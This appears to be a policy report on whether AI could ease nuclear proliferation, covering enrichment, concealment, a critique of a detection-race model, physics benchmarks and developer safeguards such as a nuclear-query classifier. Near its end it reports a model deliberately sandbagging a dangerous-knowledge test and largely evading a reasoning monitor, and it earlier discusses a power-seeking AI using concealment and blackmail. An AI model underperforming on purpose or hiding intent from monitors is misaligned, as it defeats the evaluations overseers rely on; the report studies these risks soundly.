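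Bajema and Zarka mostly agree with Montgomery. They accept that AI can record what experts know and suggest how to fix a fault, but not that it can replace a technician's dexterity and judgement. Many of their interviewees thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot use the answers. They add that AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same institution, so a programme may need new skills to use AI. However, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, though they are writing about biology.

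The disagreement shrinks when the skills are considered separately. Diagnosing a failed machine mostly takes reasoning from readings and past cases, and AI is likely to become very good at that. Careful manual work on corrosive or radioactive material needs trained hands, or robots that can match them. A large project also has to be managed for years without political interference, and Hymans blames the lack of such management for most of the failures since 1970. A dictator who ignores his scientists can ignore an AI system just as easily. But if AI let a project run with a tenth of the staff, the project would be easier to manage, so AI could help even badly run states.

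The VCDNP study is also likely to become outdated quickly. It appeared in September 2025, when one could still describe public AI models mainly as imitators of internet text that often make things up. Bajema and Zarka wrote that the need for tacit knowledge could fall faster if AI began to advance science on its own or worked through capable robots. The first condition is now partly met, at least in mathematics. Developers and governments directly test whether today's models give real help with nuclear work, and those tests are better evidence than either side's analogies.

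### Time, and robots that build

Most of the argument so far concerns research, where better design could save the most time. With SILEX, halving the years spent on physics and engineering would have saved about six times as much time as halving the period GLE plans to spend on full-sized equipment and construction.

Some people expect AI to speed up construction as well. AI systems would direct robots to make parts and more robots in factories, and to work day and night on building sites. A state with such an industry could turn a finished design into a plant in months. Bajema and Zarka list robots, including humanoid ones, among several developments that could change their conclusions, but do not estimate how much time robots would save.

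There is very little evidence on this yet. CounterPunch's *AI and Nuclear Proliferation*, an opinion piece in a left-wing American magazine, quotes a US Department of Energy plan to use AI to design, license, make, build and run nuclear reactors. The department aims to make schedules at least twice as fast. That target also covers design and licensing, and it hasn't been shown to be achievable, so it isn't evidence that anyone can build twice as fast. Reactors are also a different kind of project from enrichment plants.

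History suggests that construction can be fast even without robots. K-25 took under two years because the government gave its builders as much money and labour as they could use. Urenco has no reason to pay for such speed, so its next plant will take much longer. Cheap robot labour could let many more governments build at a wartime pace.

Robots could also shorten the wait between a plant's opening and its first bomb's worth of HEU. If one plant takes a year to make that much, a plant with ten times the capacity would take about five weeks. If automated factories made enrichment machines cheap, a government could build more of them and finish before others could respond. But it would need enough uranium to feed them all, and a bigger plant is easier to see.

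A country with enough advanced robots to do all this would already be a strong industrial power. If Kemp is right, most such countries could make a bomb now. States that have struggled to make one, such as Libya, would have to import the robots, and exporters might restrict them as they restrict machine tools today. The robots would help weaker states only once they were cheap, common and able to work with little supervision.

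### Concealment

AI could remove some of the evidence that has exposed secret programmes. If simulations replace experiments, outsiders have fewer tests to observe, and if a state makes its own parts, intelligence agencies have fewer purchases to trace. Montgomery adds that a government could use fabricated images and false stories as cover. Replacing staff with software may matter even more, because people have been among the best sources of information about hidden plants, and fewer of them would be in a position to defect.

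Most physical signs of enrichment would remain. Montgomery notes that a building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and he says heat probably led to the discovery of Kangson, a suspected North Korean enrichment site. Machines designed by an AI system would give off as much heat too, unless they used less energy. They would also still need uranium and leave traces of it.

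Using AI would also create some evidence of a nuclear programme. Digital files are easy to copy, but Montgomery notes that an intelligence agency that intercepts them learns what their owner intends. A programme that relied on a commercial AI service would send its questions to a foreign company. A state could avoid this by running a model on its own computers, which is why Montgomery and Degtyarev regard algorithms as practically impossible to control. They would have governments monitor transfers of sensitive plant data and advanced computing equipment instead. Computing equipment has so many other buyers that its purchase would be weak evidence of a nuclear programme. Plant data is better to protect, since a state that obtained Urenco's records would gain much of what its own engineers lacked.

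### Who would gain

Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that states with plenty of money and expertise would gain the most from AI, and small groups the least. Such states can build their own models and train them on classified data, while a small group would depend on public models and would still have no uranium and no plant. This ranking is plausible for AI as a research tool, but it would be less reliable if AI found a process so simple that its users needed little skill, because that would help even groups with few resources.

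A terrorist group would need the largest improvement, because AI does not give it a safe place to build. Even if enrichment took only five people, the group would still have to find uranium and build a weapon. But such a group also has the fewest reasons to hold back, so even a small chance of success deserves attention.

For a state without nuclear weapons, the effect of AI would depend on what is stopping it from building them. Japan or Germany could build a bomb without AI, and both refrain for political reasons. A very weak state would have trouble using the technology at all. AI would probably make the most difference to countries with money and a fair number of engineers but no experience of a project like this. Allison and Herzog argue that some governments that gave up on the bomb because it was too complex may come to see it as feasible. No one has counted these governments, and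 specialists had not reached a settled view by March 2026. Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and the Bomb* (2026), a discussion between a former CIA official and two nuclear policy experts, still presented it as an open question whether new technology would make the bomb easier for states to build.

Demand for AI could also help such a government indirectly. CounterPunch argues that a state could say its new enrichment and reprocessing plants were meant to help power data centres. Governments have long used electricity as a cover story, and a worldwide rush to build reactors would make it more believable.

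States that already have nuclear weapons would find AI useful for maintaining warheads, guiding missiles and analysing intelligence. Cheaper fissile material would be less useful to those with the largest arsenals, because the world already has enough separated plutonium to make several times as many warheads as now exist. It would matter more to a country with a small arsenal and limited production, such as North Korea, which could expand its arsenal faster.

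The last candidate is an AI system that seeks power for itself. Allison and Herzog deliberately exclude this case, calling it a different class of risk. The research organisation RAND came closer to it in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 study that considered nuclear war, engineered germs and climate change. RAND found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war, as quoted by The Sociable.

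Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Even if AI launched every warhead in the world, he writes, some people would probably survive, because humans live in too many places. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. To wipe out humanity, he adds, an AI would have to adopt that goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its intentions, and keep going after society collapsed.

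RAND's conclusion about nuclear war depends partly on the number of warheads, and a cheap way to make fissile material could raise that number. But the increase would have to be very large to matter. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, nearly six times as many as today. The argument that people are widely scattered also applies to a bigger arsenal, but less strongly.

A few bombs might be enough for an AI system that wanted power, because it could use them for blackmail and would not need to kill everyone. To make them secretly, it would need a plant, uranium and either human helpers or capable robots, and it would have to keep all of this hidden for as long as a government would. RAND's requirements of physical control, persuasion and concealment also apply here. An AI system that could meet them might find it easier to gain influence over a government that already has nuclear weapons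 than to start its own enrichment programme.

### Could a cheaper bomb let one side dominate?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The United States came closest to having one through nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb. Even then, it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Anyone who invented a cheaper way to make the material today would face several rivals that already have large nuclear arsenals.

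More warheads would not remove the threat of retaliation. Bostrom describes a rough stability between the superpowers by the mid-1960s, when each had enough weapons that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. Missile submarines were especially important because it was almost impossible to find and sink them all at once. Doubling a state's stock of HEU would not help it find submarines. Extra warheads would be more useful against missile silos, whose positions are known, but each would also need a missile to carry it, and cheap uranium would not reduce the cost of missiles.

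AI could threaten this stability more directly. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, so that whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's weapons and escape serious harm. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes the same danger, that a country with a lead in AI might be able to cripple a rival's nuclear forces before they can respond. A country with that ability could dominate with its existing warheads, so cheaper fissile material would add very little to its position.

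A cheaper bomb would probably shift power from strong countries to weak ones. Strong countries have the most to lose when weak ones can threaten nuclear retaliation, and North Korea has shown that a poor state can make attacking it very dangerous. A country that invented a new process might keep it secret for some years and use that time to build an arsenal or threaten neighbours that had none. But the Soviet Union needed only four years to end the American monopoly, and rivals with their own AI might need less. After that, more governments would have nuclear weapons, and each would have to guard them from theft and avoid using them by mistake.

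## A model of the race between concealment and detection, 2025

If AI helps some governments hide nuclear programmes and others find them, the outcome depends partly on which side improves faster. In September 2025, Allison and Herzog published a mathematical model of this race in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It estimates that between almost zero and 1.44 secret weapons programmes would escape detection over ten years, depending on the speed of AI progress, investment in detection, and how many governments are tempted to start one.

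The Society for Risk Analysis gave the article a best-paper award that December, according to Herzog's *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award* (2025). The two authors offer the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. That caution is justified because most of the inputs are judgements and the highest results lie close to limits set by those inputs.

### How the model works

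The first index, P, stands for technologies that help a secret programme, such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software. The second, D, stands for technologies that help detect one, such as satellites and sensors. Neither has a unit. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, because most specialists think detection is well ahead today. P then follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly before it levels off below a ceiling. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after crises.

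The gap between them, P minus D, determines the chance that other governments detect an attempt. The chance is 98% if detection leads by ten points and 12% if the secret programme leads by ten. It never falls below 10%, since any programme might be unlucky. The last step multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of escaping detection and adds up the result over ten years.

In symbols:

P(t) = Pmax / [1 + (Pmax/P₀ − 1) × e^(−gt)]

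RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Pr(t) = π₀ + (1 − π₀) / [1 + e^(κ × RAI(t) + θ)]

λ(t) = λ₀ × [1 + η × σ(β × (RAI(t) − τ))], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

R(T) = the integral of λ(t) × [1 − Pr(t)] from year 0 to year T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| t, T | Years since 2025; length of the period studied | T = 10 |
| P(t), P₀ | Index of technologies that help a secret programme; its starting value | P₀ = 20 |
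| Pmax | Ceiling on P | 120 |
| g | Growth rate of P per year | 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19 |
| D(t) | Index of detection | Starts at 50 |
| RAI(t) | "Relative Advantage Index", the gap between P and D | Starts at −30 |
| Pr(t) | Chance that an attempt is detected | At least 10% |
| π₀ | Floor under that chance | 0.10 |
| κ | How sharply the chance responds to the gap | 0.4, or 0.6 with better sensors |
| θ | Shifts the detection curve sideways | 0 |
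| λ(t), λ₀ | Attempts per year; the basic rate | λ₀ = 0.05 |
| η | Largest proportional increase in attempts | 0, or 3 with opportunism |
| τ | Lead around which more states are tempted | 40 |
| β | How sharply temptation grows near that lead | 0.10 |
| R(T) | Expected number of undetected attempts | The result |

### The baseline case

In the baseline, P initially doubles about every three years, roughly as fast as technologies such as 3D printing advanced from 2000 to 2020. With the starting values above, P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)). Detection rises from 50 to 55 in year three and to 59 in year seven, and the rate of attempts stays at 0.05 a year.

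The lines cross when P reaches 55. Then 1 + 5e^(−0.23t) equals 120/55, or about 2.18, so e^(−0.23t) is about 0.236 and t is about 6.3 years. The chance of catching an attempt falls quickly around that date, from 97% in year five to 14% in year eight. The second upgrade comes too late to restore the lead, because P has reached 60 by then.

Soon after the lines cross, nine in ten attempts escape detection, which makes about 0.045 undetected attempts a year (0.05 × 0.9). The lines cross at 6.3 years, leaving 3.7 years of the decade, and 3.7 × 0.045 gives the published result, R, of 0.17 undetected attempts. Allison and Herzog treat attempts as independent random events and use the formula 1 − e^(−R) to convert this into a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade.

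The same shortcut, 0.045 times the number of years left after the lines cross, comes within 0.01 of all six of the paper's results that assume a constant rate of attempts. In effect, these results depend only on how early the lines cross within the period modeled.

### Faster AI, better detection and more attempts

The baseline is also the "Limited AI" scenario, in which language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. In "Disruptive AI", P doubles about every 25 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. In "Transformative AI", it doubles every seven months, as some measures of AI ability had been doing.

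Allison and Herzog then add a "moonshot", heavy investment that raises detection by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. Finally, they let the rate of attempts rise as the secret programme's lead grows, up to four times the basic rate. The increase represents two or three more states trying to build a bomb because they expect to go undetected.

| | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
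|---|---|---|---|
| Lines cross, usual upgrades | 6.3 years | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Undetected attempts | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Lines cross, heavy investment | 10.3 years | 7.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Undetected attempts | About 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| With opportunism, usual upgrades | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| With opportunism, heavy investment | About 0 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The pattern arises because heavy investment delays the crossing by about four years if AI is slow, by almost three in the middle case, and by only four months if AI is fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that when P grows very quickly, governments would gain more from controlling exports and AI models, or from giving states fewer reasons to want the bomb, than from better detectors.

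The near-zero result for slow AI offers limited reassurance, because P overtakes detection about four months after the ten-year count stops. Heavy investment has delayed the problem without solving it, though a four-year delay is still worthwhile.

### Results close to their limits

A rate of 0.05 attempts a year gives a total of 0.5 attempts over ten years. Under the detection floor, at least a tenth of those are detected, so the result can't exceed 0.45 however good AI becomes. The figure of 0.40 for transformative AI is 90% of that maximum. With opportunism, the rate can quadruple, which raises the maximum to 1.80, and the result of 1.44 is 80% of it. At these speeds, the results mostly reflect the assumed number of attempts.

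The support for that number is weak. Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, which adds up to 0.05 a year. As a check, they count four secret programmes exposed between 1991 and 2024, drop the two that began before 1991, and get 0.06 a year. But their count leaves out Libya, which would raise the rate to 0.09, and any programmes that nobody found. The agreement between the two estimates is also partly luck, since the states that were caught were mostly not the advanced ones in the first estimate.

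The fourfold increase is even more speculative and, by the paper's own account, rests on plausibility rather than precedent. The centrifuge made enrichment cheaper but did not set off a rush to build nuclear weapons. A reliable way to hide a weapons program might tempt governments more than the lower price did.

### Mistakes in the published version

The article prints the detection formula twice, as equations 2 and 5, with opposite signs. In equation 2, the chance of detection rises as the secret programme gets further ahead, which makes no sense. As printed, it would give about 0.32 undetected attempts for limited AI and 0.05 for transformative AI, so faster AI would reduce the danger. The published results follow equation 5, which has the correct sign, so equation 2 appears to be a misprint that did not affect the calculations.

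A claim about the detection floor matters more, because it bears on policy. Allison and Herzog write that raising the floor from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases and barely changes the baseline. But in their formula, the share of attempts that escape detection is proportional to one minus the floor. Raising the floor to 15% changes that factor from 0.90 to 0.85, which lowers the risk by about 6% in every case. Halving the risk would take a floor of 55%. The results in their appendix are consistent with the formula, as lowering the floor from 25% to 5% raises the risk by only about a quarter.

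The paper nevertheless ranks the floor as one of the two most influential factors, and therefore recommends wider sampling for radioactive traces. This calculation is a poor argument for wider sampling, though sampling may well be worth the money given its record since 1991.

Two smaller discrepancies do not change the order of the scenarios. With the printed value of β, the highest result is about 1.34 instead of 1.44. A column that is supposed to show how sensitive each scenario is to a one-point change in the gap shows only that scenario's difference from the disruptive baseline.

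The starting values make a larger difference. Allison and Herzog describe their results as stable if the initial gap changes by 20%. Starting P at 14 instead of 20 widens the gap by 20%, moves the baseline crossing to about 8.7 years and cuts the result from 0.17 to about 0.06. Starting it at 26 moves the crossing to 4.9 years and gives about 0.23. The scenarios stay in the same order, but the result varies about fourfold, which is too much to call stable.

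The model also starts with a detection probability above 99.99%, at a gap of −30, although κ was chosen to match the IAEA's target of about 90%. That target is the wrong one to use here, because it applies to the diversion of nuclear material that inspectors already monitor. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion*, by researchers at American laboratories and the IAEA, estimates such probabilities with a simulation that uses the number of items in a stock, the number of measurements and the size of the measurement errors. Inspectors don't have these data for a plant they don't know exists.

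### The ceiling assumes the answer

The most important input is the ceiling of 120. Allison and Herzog accept that even extremely capable AI could not remove the need for materials and production capacity, and they intend the ceiling to represent those limits. But they call it a "stylized proxy" and do not derive it from any quantity of uranium, plant size or number of staff.

The paper tests ceilings from 100 to 140 for the technologies that help a secret programme. Detection reaches only 59 with the usual upgrades and 82 with heavy investment, so those technologies can eventually overtake it in every version tested. A ceiling of 45 would represent a programme that stays visible, however clever its designers are, because of its tonnes of uranium, trained staff and contamination. With that ceiling, the transformative case gives less than 0.01 undetected attempts instead of 0.40.

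No evidence favours a ceiling of 45 over one of 120. The earlier discoveries suggest that even a better-designed programme would leave many signs, which favours a lower ceiling where inspectors have access and intelligence agencies are watching. A higher ceiling might be reasonable for a state that shuts inspectors out. The main dispute is whether physical limits keep secret programmes detectable, and choosing a ceiling means assuming an answer before the calculation starts.

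P also combines two abilities that may grow at different speeds. Allison and Herzog define it as the ability to evade detection, but they base its growth on technologies that mainly help people design and make things. Better simulations could help engineers design a better enrichment machine without making the plant harder to find. In the fastest scenario, P overtakes detection in 2026. AI did improve very fast that year, but Iran's plant at Isfahan stayed hidden because Iran kept inspectors out, which doesn't require AI.

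That case exposes another gap, because detection in the model can only improve and never gets worse.

The model omits lead time. It gives each attempt a single chance of detection that depends on the year of the attempt, whereas a real programme can be detected for as long as it lasts. If the 10% floor were a yearly chance, a six-year project would have a 47% chance of discovery, and a two-year project would have a 19% chance. The model cannot represent how a faster process would help a programme avoid detection.

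An undetected attempt does not necessarily produce a bomb. Many past programmes failed for reasons unrelated to detection. None of the model's formulas covers whether a programme works, yet Allison and Herzog at one point describe undetected attempts as successful.

### What the model is good for

The absolute numbers deserve little weight, but the point about timing does not depend on them. If detection improves only after secret programmes have taken the lead, the improvement achieves nothing unless it is large enough to regain the lead. When AI is advancing quickly, a modest upgrade now can therefore help more than a large one later. New sensors and inspection methods also take years to approve, so there is good reason to start before anyone knows which scenario is right.

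The model also helps people see where they disagree. Someone who expects more attempts can change λ₀, and someone who thinks uranium and buildings will always reveal a programme can lower the ceiling. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that the structure and assumptions of a risk analysis can affect its results. Allison and Herzog provide a version of the model that runs in a web browser, so readers can change its assumptions and see how much the results change.

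The model would be more useful if it had separate indices for making material and for hiding the work, a lead time for each programme, and a yearly chance of discovery. Past programmes could supply rough values for the lead time and the chance of discovery. The model could then compare a quick but conspicuous process with a slow one that is easy to hide.

Allison and Herzog propose that governments, inspectors and technology companies work together to develop detection tools faster, with prizes for new methods and regular exercises in which experts look for new routes to a bomb. Governments have shown little collective interest so far. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, report that specific language on AI-related nuclear risks was cut from the final draft at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation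 Treaty. They describe the danger more mildly than the model's top figures might suggest, writing that AI "may eventually" help states past the obstacles to building a bomb.

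## What AI systems can do and what developers check, 2025 to 2026

The best AI models of 2026 can do almost any well-posed calculation in theoretical physics. They are much less reliable at running a whole research project, and neither result is strong evidence of how well they could develop physical equipment. Their developers publish detailed findings on biological weapons and hacking but very little on nuclear weapons, partly because much of what a tester would need to know is classified.

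### Calculations with a known answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day without AI, and experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. The study tested AI agents, which are models with tools such as web search and a computer to write programs on, without giving them hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46 correctly.

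When the specialists looked again at several other apparent errors by Astra, they found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

Without web search, Astra and Opus each still solved 46 problems, so they seem to have memorised much of the physics literature. The other models did worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 solved only about half the problems without search. They are the only two of these models that anyone can download, so a government could use them in secret.

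The researchers ran each agent only once, so the exact scores could shift a little. A bigger limitation is that the problems were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known methods to extend a known result. A physicist normally reaches such a calculation late, after building a theory, finding a good question about it and turning that question into something a person can compute. In the researchers' experience, which they say they cannot quantify, current agents choose problems poorly and are not good at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard.

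Still, some of the theoretical work on new routes to a bomb is nearly routine calculation. Snyder's model of a laser plant and the theoretical objections to the hafnium bomb both applied known physics. If Astra's score carries over to problems like these, screening ideas now takes little time or money and no longer requires a rare specialist.

### Whole research projects

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sets a broader test. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, based on projects that had taken about 270 days on average. The agent gets a brief like one the head of a laboratory might give at the start of a project. It has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it must produce the right numbers and meet every requirement the physicist considers essential.

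Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 46 passes in 168 attempts. Five models were run on both tests. The table's first column of results comes from Chandra and colleagues, and the other two come from You and colleagues.

| Model | Calculations right, with web search | Projects with the right numbers | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 46% | 27% |
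| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 11% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 7% | 4% |

The middle column may be the better guide to how useful an agent would be to a weapons programme, which does not need a publishable paper. Even by that measure, the best agents failed more often than they succeeded.

To find out why, physicists went through all 168 attempts that Astra made at a slightly lower effort setting. The graders had wrongly failed nine of them, so the true pass rates are probably a little higher than published. Of the 143 attempts marked as failures, 48% showed a lack of rigour and 34% a lack of physical intuition. Ignorance of physics was much less common. Often an agent checked its result with a test that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the test could not reveal the mistake. Some agents could not tell which source of error mattered most in an experiment,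 or kept adjusting the wrong setting while looking for a fault. These weaknesses would hinder the development of a machine, where much of the work is finding out why the machine doesn't behave as calculated.

An organisation could try to make up for this by running an agent many times. Given three attempts at each task, Opus got the right numbers at least once on 63% of the tasks. But the researchers could pick out the good attempts because they already had the answers. Engineers with several designs for a new enrichment process would have no answers to check against, and might have to build more than one design to find out which worked.

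The scores are also rising quickly, so it would be unwise to count on agents staying this unreliable for long. Claude Opus 5 passed about 10% of its attempts, while Opus 5.5 passed 27%. OpenAI's Sol models went from 7% in version 5.6 to 20% in version 6.1.

### From calculation to equipment

The agents in both tests worked only on computers and handled no apparatus. When a task concerned an experiment, they used files that the physicists had supplied.

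AI has started to run physical experiments in other fields. A paper by You and colleagues cites several systems that operate laboratory instruments, including an AI agent studied in 2026 that worked on air-sensitive lithium compounds in a "self-driving" laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. This approach suits research with small samples and short trials better than it suits enrichment, where each trial may need a new machine and a long run.

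Developers have examined practical skill most closely in biology. They usually release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 60 multiple-choice questions whose answers people normally learn only by doing the work or by knowing those who do. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if its refusals count as correct answers, while the experts' most common answers scored 80%. Astra scored 41% on another 108 questions, which asked it to find and fix an error in a laboratory procedure. A strong expert scored 54%.

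These results are evidence that AI can supply some tacit knowledge. But both come from written tests, in which someone has already noticed that the experiment went wrong and described it clearly. An operator in a plant has to notice the fault and then repair it by hand.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a more realistic test of the model. Five biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with an AI specialist to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Some were experts in plant disease and others were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, so the model had supplied much of the specialist knowledge, at least for a written plan.

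In separate exercises on weapons, experts found that the model got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and played down practical obstacles until challenged. Users who knew the subject caught more of these errors than those who didn't. The testers also reported that the model rarely produced new ideas and settled on the same design whatever they asked. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

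If nuclear engineering is similar, AI would most help teams that already have competent engineers who can recognise an incorrect result. That supports the view that countries with some industry but no enrichment experience would gain more than terrorist groups.

### Nuclear risk in the developers' frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI measures these abilities in each major model and has set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. The framework puts nuclear and radiological threats in a second group of risks, which OpenAI does not yet track this way.

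OpenAI's framework defines nuclear risk broadly enough to include a new way of making fissile material. The definition covers any model that could "significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat" without anyone detecting it. But the framework sets no threshold for this ability and says only that OpenAI may respond by strengthening its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

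In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework also explains the company's cautious treatment of nuclear weapons. Building one takes classified expertise, special equipment and fissile material, and OpenAI argues that such work "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The framework ranks models in three tiers by how much they could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, but it defines the upper two tiers only for biology and chemistry.

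OpenAI tested an earlier model, o1, on nuclear subjects. It recruited nine specialists to see how far a version of o1 without safety training could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. It also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, some about enrichment technology, and 87 harder ones that called for expert and tacit knowledge. The company's ratings for GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, but do not include a nuclear rating.

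Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has long sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons. However, another of the company's risk categories could cover the invention of a new process for making nuclear weapons material. That category concerns AI that can dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, and Anthropic's examples include energy and weapons development.

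Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached this level because the model had not doubled the pace of the company's own AI progress for a sustained period and could not come close to replacing its researchers. Both reasons are about AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons research. A model could be worse than Anthropic's staff at building AI and still be very good at applied physics.

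### The nuclear classifier

The most detailed public account of a nuclear safeguard describes a classifier, a program that sorts conversations by subject. Anthropic built it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch that August.

NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that might distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company.

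Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on invented prompts to protect the conversations of Anthropic's users and NNSA's secrets. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Those percentages imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones, too few to show that false alarms are rare. A program that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a 9% chance of making no errors on 80 of them. Among real users, harmless questions about nuclear subjects must far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small error rate could make most of the alarms false.

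In real use, the classifier raised some false alarms when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second program cleared these conversations by reviewing several of them together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. At that stage, it covered only part of Claude's traffic.

A classifier like this screens what users ask and does not measure what the model can do. It also depends on signs that officials know to look for. Early research on a new process might show few of those signs because it could closely resemble civilian work on lasers or isotopes.

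Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Its account gives the classifier's scores but no findings from the year of NNSA testing, so it doesn't show how much help the models could have given a weapons programme. Any detailed results are probably classified. The company says its work with the agency continues.

Classifiers also protect only the models that a company runs itself. Lackner and Kara warn that users can easily disable the safeguards on models they download.

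### Theft and sabotage first

The Frontier Model Forum would put most of the effort into checking whether AI could help someone steal material usable in a bomb, or sabotage a nuclear site in a way that released a lot of radiation. It focuses on these two outcomes because the experts at its workshops considered them the most serious, according to its January 2026 update.

The Forum has a practical reason for this choice, since people can study the security of buildings and computers without access to weapons secrets. Because it sees material rather than knowledge as the bottleneck, it also suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than testing what AI models know. In biology and chemistry, by contrast, it finds it easier to identify knowledge that is dangerous by itself.

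The experts Lackner and Kara consulted thought AI would help an attacker mainly with choosing a target and planning, because a model can draw conclusions from more public documents than a person could read. The attacker would probably still have to get inside the most dangerous sites. Some of the experts doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also search large collections of documents. Lackner and Kara expect most of the burden to fall on those who run and regulate nuclear sites, because AI developers cannot block every kind of misuse.

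For terrorism, these priorities make sense. Terrorist groups cannot make their own material today, so better guards reduce the risk whatever AI can do.

However, the approach assumes that making the material will stay hard. Both reports are about attacks on civilian sites, but securing existing stocks would not stop a government that wants to produce its own uranium or plutonium.

The Forum's point about knowledge depends on the same assumption. A description of the gas centrifuge is of limited use to someone who cannot build and run a plant. If a model found a process so simple that a small team could carry it out with ordinary equipment, the description itself would be dangerous, more like instructions for making a virus.

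Nobody has shown that such a process is possible, so governments have no good reason to take money away from guarding existing material. But testing a few leading models for the ability to find one would cost far less than protecting every site, and they could do both.

### Could a test reveal a model that can invent a process?

Most of the published tests can't show whether a model can come up with a new idea, because they compare its answer with one that somebody already has. This includes the multiple-choice questions for o1 and both physics benchmarks, although *FrontierPhysics* comes closer to testing for new ideas because the agent has to find its own method.

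Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Agents had not made a comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. One likely reason is that an agent can check its proofs by computer and discard many bad attempts with little effort. It could not test an enrichment process this way, because somebody would have to build it.

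Testers with security clearance are better placed to check whether a model can invent, because they know of enrichment methods, or details of methods, that have never been public and that the model is unlikely to have memorised. They could ask it to improve on the published processes and see whether it arrives at any of the secret features. If it did, that would be good evidence of inventive ability, even though the testers already knew the idea. NNSA may already have tried something like this with Claude.

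Developers could also check models' answers against physical results, as OpenAI does in biology. It asks its models to predict laboratory measurements, such as how small changes to a protein affect its function. Astra stayed below the company's highest threshold on the four such tests OpenAI now uses. For industrial processes, a developer could ask a model to design a harmless chemical separation, have engineers build it, and compare it with the best existing method. This would be slower and more expensive than asking a set of questions, but it would test the relevant ability without producing a recipe for weapons material.

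Even a well-designed test can underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI treats its results as a lower limit because longer runs or better tools might reveal more. A model could also hide an ability on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a program that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same program caught nearly all of the deliberate errors made by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

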